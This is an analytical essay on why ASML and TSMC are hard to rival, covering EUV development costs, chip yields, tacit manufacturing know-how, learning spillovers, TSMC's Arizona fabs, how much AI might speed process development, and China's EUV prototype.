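Nikon and Canon, the market leaders when ASML started out, both worked on EUV, but the American government refused to let them join the laboratory consortium because it feared Japanese competition. It admitted ASML on the condition that the company open an American research center and buy 55 percent of the components for machines sold in the United States from American suppliers, a promise that Works in Progress says nobody enforced. Silicon Valley Group, an American firm, was the only established toolmaker in the consortium from the start. ASML bought it in 2001 and became the only equipment maker with a share in the results.

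Exclusion put the Japanese companies at a disadvantage but doesn't fully explain why they gave up. Japan had its own national EUV programs, and Nikon was still reporting on its EUV work in 2013. It told shareholders that year that progress had fallen short of its plans, and it didn't mention EUV in any later annual report.

By then Nikon had much less money to spend on EUV. Its failed bet on a different light source had helped ASML take two thirds of the lithography market by 2010, and ASML could charge $55 million for a machine while Nikon got $30 million for a comparable one. Nikon and Canon also preferred to develop the main parts themselves and worked little with outsiders, so they had to solve every problem at their own expense. ASML shared the work with its suppliers, and its customers covered part of the cost.

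A rough calculation suggests that the market was also too small for a second developer. At the end of 2021, chipmakers were using 127 of ASML's latest generation of EUV machines. At $120 million each, these would have brought in about $15 billion. If half of that covered the cost of building them, the remaining $7.6 billion would have been only slightly more than the $6.5 billion that MIT Technology Review gives for ASML's research spending up to 2017. Two companies with equal sales would each have had $3.8 billion to cover similar research spending, and competition would probably have lowered the price. This leaves out income from servicing the machines, which would have to be large to close the gap.

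ASML's monopoly came from both technical difficulty and market size. EUV was so hard that it cost billions to develop, and until about 2021 sales were only large enough to repay one company. If development had cost a tenth as much, or if chipmakers had wanted ten times as many machines, Nikon might have had good reason to continue developing EUV machines.

Market size protects ASML less than it used to. In 2022 the company was aiming to make around 60 EUV machines a year. On the same assumptions, a rival with half of those sales would have $1.8 billion a year left over and could recover $6.5 billion in under four years. Demand for AI chips makes the market larger still. But the rival would first have to spend for many years with nothing to sell, and ASML could cut its prices once a competing machine appeared.

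A rival would also need suppliers. ASML reportedly makes only 15 percent of an EUV machine itself, and about 5,000 companies supply the rest. ASML owns Cymer and holds 24.9 percent of Zeiss's chip optics business, and a Trumpf executive has described Trumpf and ASML as a "virtually merged company." A rival could not simply order the same mirrors and lasers, so it would have to develop its own or persuade other firms to do so. Chipmakers also buy their other EUV supplies from few companies. VerWey lists only two makers of the blank plates for EUV masks, AGC and Hoya, both Japanese.

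These suppliers limit ASML too. When ASML tried to raise production in 2022, the head of its EUV factory said the hardest part was increasing the suppliers' capacity. ASML cannot ship a machine without Zeiss's mirrors or Trumpf's laser, and neither would be easy to replace. Zeiss and Trumpf therefore hold some of the know-how that keeps competitors out, which gives them a claim on the profits.

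## Why owning the same machines does not give the same chips

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy EUV machines from ASML, and Intel got the first High-NA machine. But owning the same machines does not seem to have made them equally good at making chips. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market and Samsung had 5.9 percent, according to 鲍's article *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

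Part of the gap comes from yield. Samsung's yield on its 2-nanometer process rose from about 30 percent in mid-2025 to nearly 60 percent in September 2026, according to unnamed industry sources who spoke to the Korean outlet ChosunBiz. Intel's rival process, 18A, reportedly reached 70 percent in November (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). Its yields had varied from one wafer to the next, a problem Intel had reportedly fixed by July (Shilov, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*).

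TSMC's yield is the hardest to establish. Its 2025 annual report describes the progress of 2-nanometer yields as excellent (TSMC). 陳's *三雄爭霸*, a Taiwanese commentary from September 2026, gives unsourced figures of 65 to 75 percent for TSMC, 55 to 65 for Intel and 40 to 50 for Samsung. Its range for Samsung is about ten points or more below what ChosunBiz heard that month. On these numbers, TSMC's yield is probably higher than Samsung's, but Intel may already have caught up with TSMC.

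By 陳's figures, TSMC also fits more transistors into a square millimeter, 313 million to Samsung's 231 million, so the same design would need about 35 percent more area at Samsung. In some tests, Samsung's first 2-nanometer phone chip used more power than the Qualcomm chip it competes with.

A foundry with a lower yield has to charge less per wafer to match a competitor's cost per working chip. TSMC charges about $30,000 for a 2-nanometer wafer. If its yield is 70 percent and Samsung's is 60, Samsung would have to charge about $25,700 to match it. If the design also takes 35 percent more area on Samsung's process, the matching price drops to about $19,000. Samsung can still find customers at a discount, especially while TSMC is short of capacity. According to *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026), Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung.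 *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung's contract chipmaking business could be running at nearly full capacity in the second half of 2026.

### How small losses add up

Suppose two fabs run a process with 1,000 steps. At the first fab, each step goes right on 99.9 percent of chips, so 37 percent of chips (0.999^1000) get through all the steps. At the second, each step goes right on 99.99 percent of chips, and the yield is 90 percent. An engineer who studied any single step would barely see a difference between the two fabs.

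Bigger chips are harder to make because each one has more room for a defect. If fatal defects land on the wafer at random, the share of chips that escape them is

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter, and A is the chip's area in square centimeters. A phone chip might be about one square centimeter, and the largest AI chips are about eight.

| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
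|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |

The formula underestimates how many large chips will work. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched, and designers plan for some defects. Nvidia sells its A100 and H100 chips with about 10 percent of the circuits switched off, so a defect in that part does no harm, as Patel and Ahmad (2023) explain in *Embracing Chaos*.

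A yield figure means little without the size of the chip. If Samsung's 60 percent refers to a phone chip of one square centimeter, the line has about 0.5 defects per square centimeter, and few large AI chips made on it would be free of defects. Intel's 70 percent would mean 0.36 defects per square centimeter if its chip were the same size, but 0.18 if the chip were twice as large.

Some defects come from random variation in the light. Light arrives in particles called photons, and an EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon. The same dose of energy therefore contains about a fourteenth as many photons, and smaller counts vary more in proportion to their size. A spot that should receive 1,400 DUV photons will typically be off by about 37, or 3 percent. With EUV, the same spot should receive 100 photons and will typically be off by 10, or 10 percent. If too few photons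 land where a contact between two layers should go, the contact may not form. A chip can have 100 billion of these contacts, and one missing contact can make the chip fail unless it has a backup, which few do.

A fab can reduce this randomness with a longer exposure, but then the machine prints fewer wafers an hour. The fab can also change the photoresist, the mask or the design. Each chipmaker has to find out on its own line which combination works best.

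Engineers also can't measure their work exactly. Patel and Ahmad report that uncertainty in the measuring instruments can use up more than a quarter of the error a layer can tolerate. Two instruments of the same type, from the same factory, can differ so much that a fab uses each one only for certain layers. Lithography machines also differ, so a fab may try a mask on several EUV machines and then use it only on the one that gives the fewest defects. Engineers repeat this matching when they clean or replace a mask. A 5-nanometer design has about 81 masks, and a large fab may run hundreds of designs a year.

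Two companies that buy the same model from ASML get slightly different machines, and each has to learn how its own machine behaves.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

A new engineer can learn only some of this from manuals. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can recognize a face among thousands but usually can't explain how.

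The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics. *The TEA Set* (1974) follows British laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser from Canada. The design was published, yet no laboratory got a laser working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one. The length of one wire turned out to matter, and some builders had kept it short only because they copied the layout of a working laser.

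In their 1995 paper *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. American weapons designers told them that calculations could not settle a design without judgment, which took years of working with experienced colleagues to acquire. The first American bomb took about three years to build, and Britain's took about five, even though British scientists had worked on the American one. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, later generations would partly have to reinvent them.

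An American experiment is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources, and in about three years they produced a design that experts found credible. They never had to build it. So capable people may be able to rediscover a design on paper, but learning to make the thing still takes practice. Chipmaking is an extreme case of this difficulty in making things, because a fab has to produce millions of working chips at a profit.

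### Why a rival can't just spend more

Tacit knowledge explains why a rival can't learn TSMC's methods by reading about them. Economists and management scholars have also asked why a rich rival can't work them out on its own.

Steven Lippman and Richard Rumelt argued in *Uncertain Imitability* (1982) that differences in efficiency between firms can last because nobody is sure what causes them. In their model, a company pays to enter a market and only then discovers how efficient it is. Even the best firms don't know what makes them efficient, so a newcomer can't copy them. Say entry costs $1 billion, and one entrant in five ends up with a business worth $5 billion while the others get nothing. The winner is $4 billion ahead, but another entrant would expect only to break even. The winner's profits can therefore last even though anyone is free to enter.

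Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool's *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989) argues that some assets build up only gradually, and that doubling the spending doesn't halve the wait. It gives the example of a business student, who won't learn as much in one year as in two even with twice the teaching. The same applies to raising a fab's yield. If a full run of wafers takes three months, Samsung could fit only five runs in a row into the 15 or so months in which its yield went from 30 to nearly 60 percent. It could try many variations at once, and test a few steps without finishing the wafer, but it couldn't use the results of a full run until the run was over.

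AI should help more with finding the cause of a defect than with the wait for each wafer. Finding which of a thousand settings is responsible is largely a matter of reasoning from data. Better reasoning could also reduce the number of runs a fab needs, but the fab would still have to wait for the wafers in each run.

### How much chipmakers learn from one another

Experience protects a chipmaker from competitors only to the extent that the company can keep it to itself. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) tried to measure that extent for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. As many as 90 percent of the chips could be faulty early in a new DRAM chip's production, but with practice the figure could fall below 10 percent.

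The study used quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips. It had no data on costs, so it inferred them from prices and market shares, assuming that when firms sell at the same price, those with larger market shares have lower costs. It then estimated how costs fell as firms gained experience, counting a firm's own output in full and using the data to determine how much weight to give other firms' output.

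Costs fell by an average of 20 percent each time experience doubled. A company learned about 0.3 times as much from a chip made by another firm as from one of its own, whether or not the other firm was in the same country. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so most firms gained more experience from other firms' production than from their own.

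These numbers give a rough estimate of a leader's advantage. Suppose a leader has made 70 of the 100 million chips produced so far. Its experience is 70 + 0.3 × 30, or 79. A newcomer that has made none starts with 0.3 × 100, or 30. The leader has 2.6 times as much experience, so if costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of experience, its costs are 27 percent lower. That is a large advantage in a business with thin margins, but a government or a very rich company could afford to cover the difference for a few years.

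This may understate TSMC's advantage. Memory chips in the 1980s were much simpler than processors today, and many firms made nearly identical ones. The calculation also assumes that the newcomer can make the chip at all. But in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) find a similar learning rate, about 22 percent, in contract chipmaking from 2004 to 2019, along with strong learning across borders. They suspect that customers and suppliers who work with several chipmakers carry knowledge between them, and warn that companies can block this transfer. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, which matters for China's prospects.

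It is less clear whether a leader's experience carries over to the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found that it did in only two of the seven generations, and then only weakly. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that it carried over widely in EPROMs, another kind of memory chip. If Irwin and Klenow's finding holds for chips in general, a leader's experience gives it little advantage when a new node begins. Samsung's and Intel's recent progress fits that, but a simpler explanation is that they spent a great deal of money.

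Later work also suggests that practice alone may explain less than the early estimates imply. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds smaller learning effects in DRAM after accounting for firms making several products at once. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, attribute improvement to engineers' deliberate efforts to raise yield. When those engineers had to debug a new process, existing processes improved more slowly. Skilled engineers were the scarce input, and generally capable AI would make their analytical work plentiful.

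### Moving a process to Arizona

Hatch and Mowery also found that a company loses some knowledge when it moves a process from its development site to a factory elsewhere. Keeping the two sites close together and giving them identical equipment helped. TSMC's Arizona fabs are a large test of this, because the company is moving its processes across an ocean.

In 1996, TSMC decided to set up its first American fab, WaferTech, in Washington State, and expected costs close to those in Taiwan. According to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), operations took four years to normalize, and profit margins on identical products stayed 20 to 25 percent lower than in Taiwan.

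TSMC's Arizona project, announced in 2020, has gone better. Its first fab has produced 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American division told a webinar that the fab's yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to a participant cited by Bloomberg (Fortune, 2024). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* reports that the fab was contributing to profits by July 2026 (Chen, 2026).

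Patel and colleagues give two reasons to discount the yield figure. TSMC had been running the process in Taiwan for more than two years, so the settings it sent to Arizona already worked. Arizona also began mostly with chips of around 100 square millimeters, while a fab in Taiwan was making Nvidia chips of nearly 800. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the difference in size alone would give yields of 90 percent for the smaller chips and 45 percent for the larger ones. Arizona's 4-point lead is therefore not evidence that it is better, though it does suggest that Arizona isn't much worse.

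TSMC transferred the know-how itself, using its own engineers and suppliers, and brought construction firms from Taiwan. Collins found something similar with the laser, where knowledge traveled with people who had already made one work. A rival without TSMC's cooperation would find it much harder to acquire the same know-how.

Even TSMC had trouble in Arizona with the labor and supplies its process depends on. In April 2025, DIGITIMES reported a shortage of skilled engineers and difficulty training American workers in TSMC's methods. A TSMC executive says the company can get anything it needs within an hour in Taiwan. In Arizona, an outside company supplies the gases, and when its plant failed, impure gas ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. The fab's profit fell to $1.4 million that quarter, from $140 million the quarter before. *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout*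 (TrendForce, 2026) lists water and other utilities, regulation, visas and labor as the remaining constraints.

*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) offers a general explanation with a weak-link model, in which complex industries grow fastest in places that already have most of the capabilities they need. Data on trade and on jobs in American and Brazilian cities fit this pattern. Taiwan's main science park has at least 189 chip-related companies, while Arizona is still attracting suppliers.

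The next fabs will be a harder test because their processes are newer. TSMC finished the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025 but doesn't expect volume production of 3-nanometer chips there until the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Much of the time in between goes to installing equipment and getting it to produce usable chips consistently. Samsung's plan for Taylor, Texas, is more ambitious: it intends to make 2-nanometer chips there while still improving their yield. Liang (2026) argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that Samsung's hopes of a comeback depend on the result.

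### Could AI learn it from the logs?

Tacit knowledge may protect a company less well against AI than against people. Polanyi's own example was recognizing faces, which software learned to do from millions of photographs without anyone writing down the rules. Fabs also constantly produce examples, because they record the measurements and machine settings they use to adjust the process for individual wafers, machines and designs. A model trained on years of these records might learn what an experienced engineer knows but can't explain.

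But the records belong to the company that runs the line. TSMC has the most records for advanced chips and no reason to share them with Samsung. AI that learns from such records would therefore help the leader at least as much as its rivals.

By Irwin and Klenow's numbers, for rivals to catch up, AI would have to increase what companies learn from one another's chips by a larger proportion than what they learn from their own. If AI lets every company learn twice as much from each chip, whoever made it, the leader's experience rises from 79 to 158 and the newcomer's from 30 to 60. Both have lower costs, but the leader's are still 27 percent below the newcomer's. Suppose AI instead doubles only what companies learn from one another's chips, perhaps by helping them take apart finished products and infer how they were made. The weight on other firms' output then rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the leader's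 experience is 88 and the newcomer's is 60, and the leader's cost advantage shrinks to 12 percent.

A fab's logs are of limited use even to the fab itself. They cover only the settings engineers have tried, they include errors from the measuring instruments, and some of the data applies only to one machine. A model could suggest a better setting, but the fab would still have to run wafers to check it.

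Turning know-how into data also makes it easier to move. A company that trained a model on its lines in Taiwan could use it in Arizona on the day a new fab opened, instead of persuading hundreds of engineers to relocate. A thief could copy the model in much less time than it takes to hire away a team. As AI gets better at capturing what TSMC's engineers know, TSMC's lead will depend more on keeping such models secure.

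## How much of the difficulty AI can remove by thinking

A rival that can't get a leader's know-how has to work it out again. AI can shorten that work, but how much depends on how the time divides between thinking, building, running and measuring. Engineers think when they design a machine or process, plan trials and interpret the results. They or their suppliers also have to build each version, run it and measure what comes out. AI with general capability could take over all the thinking, but the other three activities would still take as long as the equipment requires.

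### A limit on the speed-up

Let c be the share of a program's elapsed time that goes to thinking, and suppose AI thinks k times as fast as people. The program then speeds up by the factor

1 / ((1 − c) + c/k)

In a ten-year program with c = 0.6, people spend six years thinking and four on physical work. AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the six years to about seven months and the whole program to 4.6 years. Infinitely fast AI would still leave the four years of physical work.

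However, choosing trials better also reduces the amount of physical work. If AI chooses them well enough to need only half as many, the four years become two. The table shows how long the same ten-year program takes for different values of c.

| Share of time spent thinking | AI thinks ten times as fast | AI thinks instantly | AI thinks instantly and halves the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 years | 7 years | 3.5 years |
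| 60% | 4.6 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1 year | 0.5 years |

If thinking takes up only 30 percent of the time, halving the trials saves more than making the thinking instant.

It is easy to overestimate c. Engineers may do a lot of thinking as they analyze last month's wafers while the next batch is in the fab, but thinking faster wouldn't bring that batch out any sooner. Some physical steps are also very long. ZEISS needs about a year to make a High-NA mirror, so a program that has to try three versions one after another takes at least three years.

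*Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024) reports figures for etching at Lam Research, an American company that makes etching machines. Trying one recipe, meaning one combination of machine settings, takes half a day in the laboratory and costs about $1,000. To see the shape of a deep, narrow hole, engineers need an electron microscope, which can take 12 to 120 hours and destroys the sample. An AI that chose the next recipe instantly could still wait days for the last result. A better instrument might help more than better reasoning, since Gottscho estimates that measuring the holes in real time would shorten the cycle a hundredfold.

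### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research tested how far algorithms could reduce the number of trials in process development (*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, 2023). They turned the work into a game in which each player had to find a recipe for etching a deep hole in silicon dioxide. A recipe had 11 settings, such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature, and its result had to meet six targets, including the hole's depth and width. Real wafers vary too much for a fair contest, so the players tried their recipes on a simulator, at a notional cost of $1,000 per recipe plus $1,000 per batch. A random recipe had a 0.003 percent chance of meeting the targets.

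Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. The best of them met all six targets for $105,000. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. All of them improved quickly at first, then struggled to meet all the targets at once.

The three algorithms used Bayesian optimization, a standard method that estimates how the settings affect the result and uses that estimate to choose the next trial. They started from 32 random recipes, with no physics built in. Each algorithm ran 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. Kanarik and colleagues let one losing run continue, and it reached the targets at a cost of $739,000.

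They then let the best engineer start and an algorithm finish. With an early handover, the algorithms still lost more often than they won. At the best handover point, the median cost with the best algorithm was $52,000, including the engineer's share. A later handover cost more because the engineer's extra trials gave the algorithm little useful information. Kanarik explained in an interview with Silicon Semiconductor, *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*, that the algorithms struggled early because they had no information about which ranges of settings were promising. Near the target, the algorithms could adjust all the settings at once, whereas the engineers nearly always changed only one or two at a time.

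This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The engineers won the early stage because they knew some physics and chemistry, which the algorithms lacked. A modern language model is trained on a great deal of text about plasma etching, so it could probably supply some of that knowledge.

Later work has tried to do without the engineer. In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to imitate an etching machine and another to work backward from the desired hole to the machine's settings. Their method found a good recipe in five rounds. They compare this with at least 20 for the human-algorithm team in the Lam contest and 84 for the senior engineer working alone.

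The comparison overstates the new method's advantage. Its "machine" was also a simulation, and the five rounds don't include the data used to train the imitation. Such data can be expensive to collect on real equipment. Lam trained a similar network on 240,533 simulated recipes, at a cost of about $30,000. At $1,000 each, the same number of real trials would cost about $240 million.

In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 the whole job of tuning atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. If each exposure is long enough, the surface can take up no more gas and the film grows by the same amount every cycle. The models had to find exposure times that were long enough for this but no longer than necessary.

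They reported success in all but one run. But when they started from very short exposures on a slow process, GPT-5's final settings gave on average only 86 percent of the full growth. When it started from longer exposures, it reached 99 percent with fewer than half as many trials. The models clearly understood the process, but their early choices could lead them to worse settings. The task was much easier than Lam's, with two settings instead of 11, and the reactor was again a simulation. Both models were more than a year old by late 2026, so current ones may do better.

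### From chip design to the production line

Gottscho asks in a slide presentation, "Why can't we design a process like we design a chip?" Chip designers can test most of their ideas in software, because engineers can model a circuit much better than they can model a plasma. AI can therefore propose a chip design, score it and try again without waiting for a laboratory. *LLM-Augmented Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Policies for Chiplet Design Space Exploration* (2026) does this for chiplets, small chips that manufacturers combine in one package. A language model suggests a search direction, a Bayesian algorithm chooses the next design, and a simulator evaluates it. In tests, this combination searched more efficiently than competing methods.

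Mathematics shows how fast a field can move when all the work happens on a computer. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a public table of the largest known networks of a certain type. The table has 126 entries, and by early October 2026 researchers had broken records in 80 of them that year, some more than once. DeBardeleben warns that older records are incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was the cause. More of the work in chip design than in chip manufacturing happens on a computer, so AI can probably erode Nvidia's technical lead in design more easily than TSMC's in production. But a new design still has to be manufactured before anyone can be sure it works.

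Engineers also prepare masks largely on computers. Light blurs fine patterns, so engineers distort the mask to make the printed shape come out right. The rules for doing this can run to tens of thousands of lines, and a rule that fixes one spot can spoil another. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that edits these rules, runs a commercial lithography simulator and records what each change did.

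Li and colleagues tested the agent on 20 small layouts, ten times each. On the layer that forms the transistors' gates, the average worst error in edge position fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometers. On the first layer of wiring, it fell from 22.1 to 15.7. Bayesian optimization barely improved either layer because it could only tune existing settings, while the agent could write new rules. The agent used a fairly small language model that ran on four Nvidia H100s. The layouts came from an academic 45-nanometer design kit, and nobody printed the results on a wafer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would hold on a modern EUV layer.

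Process control is different because AI can reduce the measuring as well as the thinking. Measuring every wafer would slow the line, so engineers developed virtual metrology, which predicts a wafer's result from the machine's sensor readings. *Development of Virtual Metrology Using Plasma Information Variables* describes how this works for etching. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* proposes a more ambitious system, in which AI would monitor the process for slow drift and correct the settings as it runs. Both approaches still need some real measurements to keep the predictions accurate.

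Automated laboratories can also run the experiments. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and automated experimentation* traces them to Adam, a 2009 system that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast, and a mobile robot that ran chemistry experiments in Liverpool in 2020. Both were specialized. DeBardeleben expects such laboratories to work best where samples, instruments and procedures are standard. That suits chipmaking, which already uses standard wafers and automatic machines. Running all night cuts the time lost between experiments, but each etch or deposition still takes as long as before.

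### More ideas than tests

AI has already made some of the thinking in biomedicine much faster. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin took hours to do the reading, planning and analysis that would take a research team weeks or months. People still had to decide which of Co-Scientist's proposals deserved time in a laboratory.

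Mathematicians are running into a similar limit, even though they need no laboratory. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben argues that the slow part is now putting the proofs into a form a computer can check, reviewing them independently and correcting them. This fits the formula, in which the steps that AI hasn't sped up take most of the remaining time as k rises. In fields that do need a laboratory, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes testing as expensive and slow, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders.

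Better ideas reduce the number of tests needed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins. In the first laboratory round, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets, while specialized models supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) attached, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, had reported 19 percent. In an easier task, redesigning the parts of small antibodies that grip their target, 70 percent of OpenAI's sequences worked.

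At a success rate of 10.9 percent, a laboratory has to test about nine protein designs for each one that works, compared with between one and two at 70 percent. But a laboratory can test hundreds of proteins side by side, so a higher success rate saves more money than time. A drug developer can also discard the failures and keep the best protein, but a fab can't do the same with individual steps, because all the steps have to work together.

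The best evidence that AI can choose experiments well comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems. They only planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each had up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, and the experiments ran one at a time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, meaning it needed less than half the machine time to get an equally good result. The uncertainty in that estimate is large, with a range from 1.15 to 4.37. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

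If AI chose hardware trials this well, the four physical years in the example would shrink to about 1.7, slightly better than the assumed halving. That would be a generous estimate for chipmaking today, because results in TasteVal usually took less than ten minutes to score and had little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be sure.

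The models were also worse than the experts at recognizing when an improvement was due to chance. The strongest experts first repeated an experiment to measure how much its results varied, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments. Measurements in a fab are also uncertain, so an engineer who usually skipped this step would waste many wafers pursuing improvements that weren't real.

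Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the 540 AI submissions they checked, but they found none in the experts' submissions either. Models also seem weaker at deciding which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time about which of two AI safety proposals was better, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. This matters less for a company trying to catch up in lithography, because it already knows what its machine has to do.

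### Can simulation replace the trials?

Simulation is the most direct way to reduce the share of work that requires physical trials. Lam's etching simulator evaluates a recipe in eight minutes for 11 cents, about 9,000 times cheaper than a real trial. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* describes a future in which engineers explore almost everything virtually and use wafers only for a few informative checks. AI can also improve the trials that remain. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even when experiments limit the speed of progress, AI can design better ones by comparing past results with competing explanations on a scale no person could match.

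But a simulator can replace trials only where it is accurate, and plasma is hard to model. Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, studied a plasma process for cutting deep holes and trenches in silicon. The simulator depends on parameters that engineers can't read off the machine's settings and that may change between machines or recipes. They fitted these parameters to a small set of electron microscope measurements, using a language model to generate the first guesses. The fitted simulator could then predict results for the same recipe under conditions not used in the fitting. So a few measurements can replace many trials, but each new recipe needs its own measurements.

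Accurate simulations are also slow. *EPreNet* reports that simulating individual particles in the plasma can take from several hours to days, which is no faster than etching a real wafer. It uses a neural network to predict the result more quickly. Faster computers and better approximations should keep reducing the time needed, and AI would help with both.

Missing data is a harder problem. DeBardeleben accepts that AI will make it easier to choose experiments and check conclusions, since both involve reasoning, but points out that no model can use a measurement nobody has made. Kanarik and colleagues expected process engineers to keep needing new data near the target, where the settings interact in complicated ways. Each new node moves the target to smaller features, and often to new materials, for which the old data is less useful.

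Halving the physical trials therefore looks realistic, and AI may well do better on processes that resemble earlier ones. Eliminating the trials would require simulators that stay accurate in conditions nobody has measured. If thinking took up 60 percent of ASML's 22 years on EUV, which is only a guess, instant thinking would have cut the total to about nine years. Halving the trials as well would have cut it to between four and five, which is still a long wait for a machine in short supply.

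Faster development would not automatically help a rival catch up. Suppose a rival is ten years behind, and AI lets every company do ten years of development in four. The rival can match today's machine in four years, but by then the leader will have made another ten years' worth of progress. Once thinking takes almost no time, the company that can run and measure the most trials learns fastest, and TSMC and ASML have far more machines to learn from than a newcomer. Expertise may also make AI more useful. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites research in which AI sped up drug discovery most at companies that knew enough to filter out false leads.

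A follower knows what worked, so it can skip many of the trials the leader paid for. It has no reason to repeat Nikon's expensive bet on crystal lenses.

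## What happened when others tried to copy or bypass the leaders

China is the best test of how much effort a follower can save. Its engineers know that EUV works and which approaches failed, some of them used to work at ASML, and the state covers much of the cost. By late 2026 China had an EUV prototype that produced light but was not known to have made any chips. It also had a few domestic DUV machines on trial and a large industry selling etching and deposition tools.

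### The machine in Shenzhen

Reuters (2025) reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. According to two people who knew the project, the machine fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's are about the size of a school bus. The team made it much bigger to get more power after failing to match ASML's size. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

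The team includes recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, some working under false names. In 2019 China began recruiting chip experts from abroad with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Reuters' sources say reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, which fits what Collins found with the laser. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* cites a 2021 survey of seven experts, who rated skilled people about as important to China's toolmakers as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined.

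The project salvages some parts from older ASML machines, buys others secondhand through intermediaries, and uses restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and reassemble them. A camera films each desk, and anyone who succeeds gets a bonus. Salvage may be enough for one prototype, but a production line would need a steady supply of new parts. The optics are the biggest gap. Researchers have struggled to obtain anything like ZEISS's, and the system an institute in Changchun developed still needs a lot of refinement.

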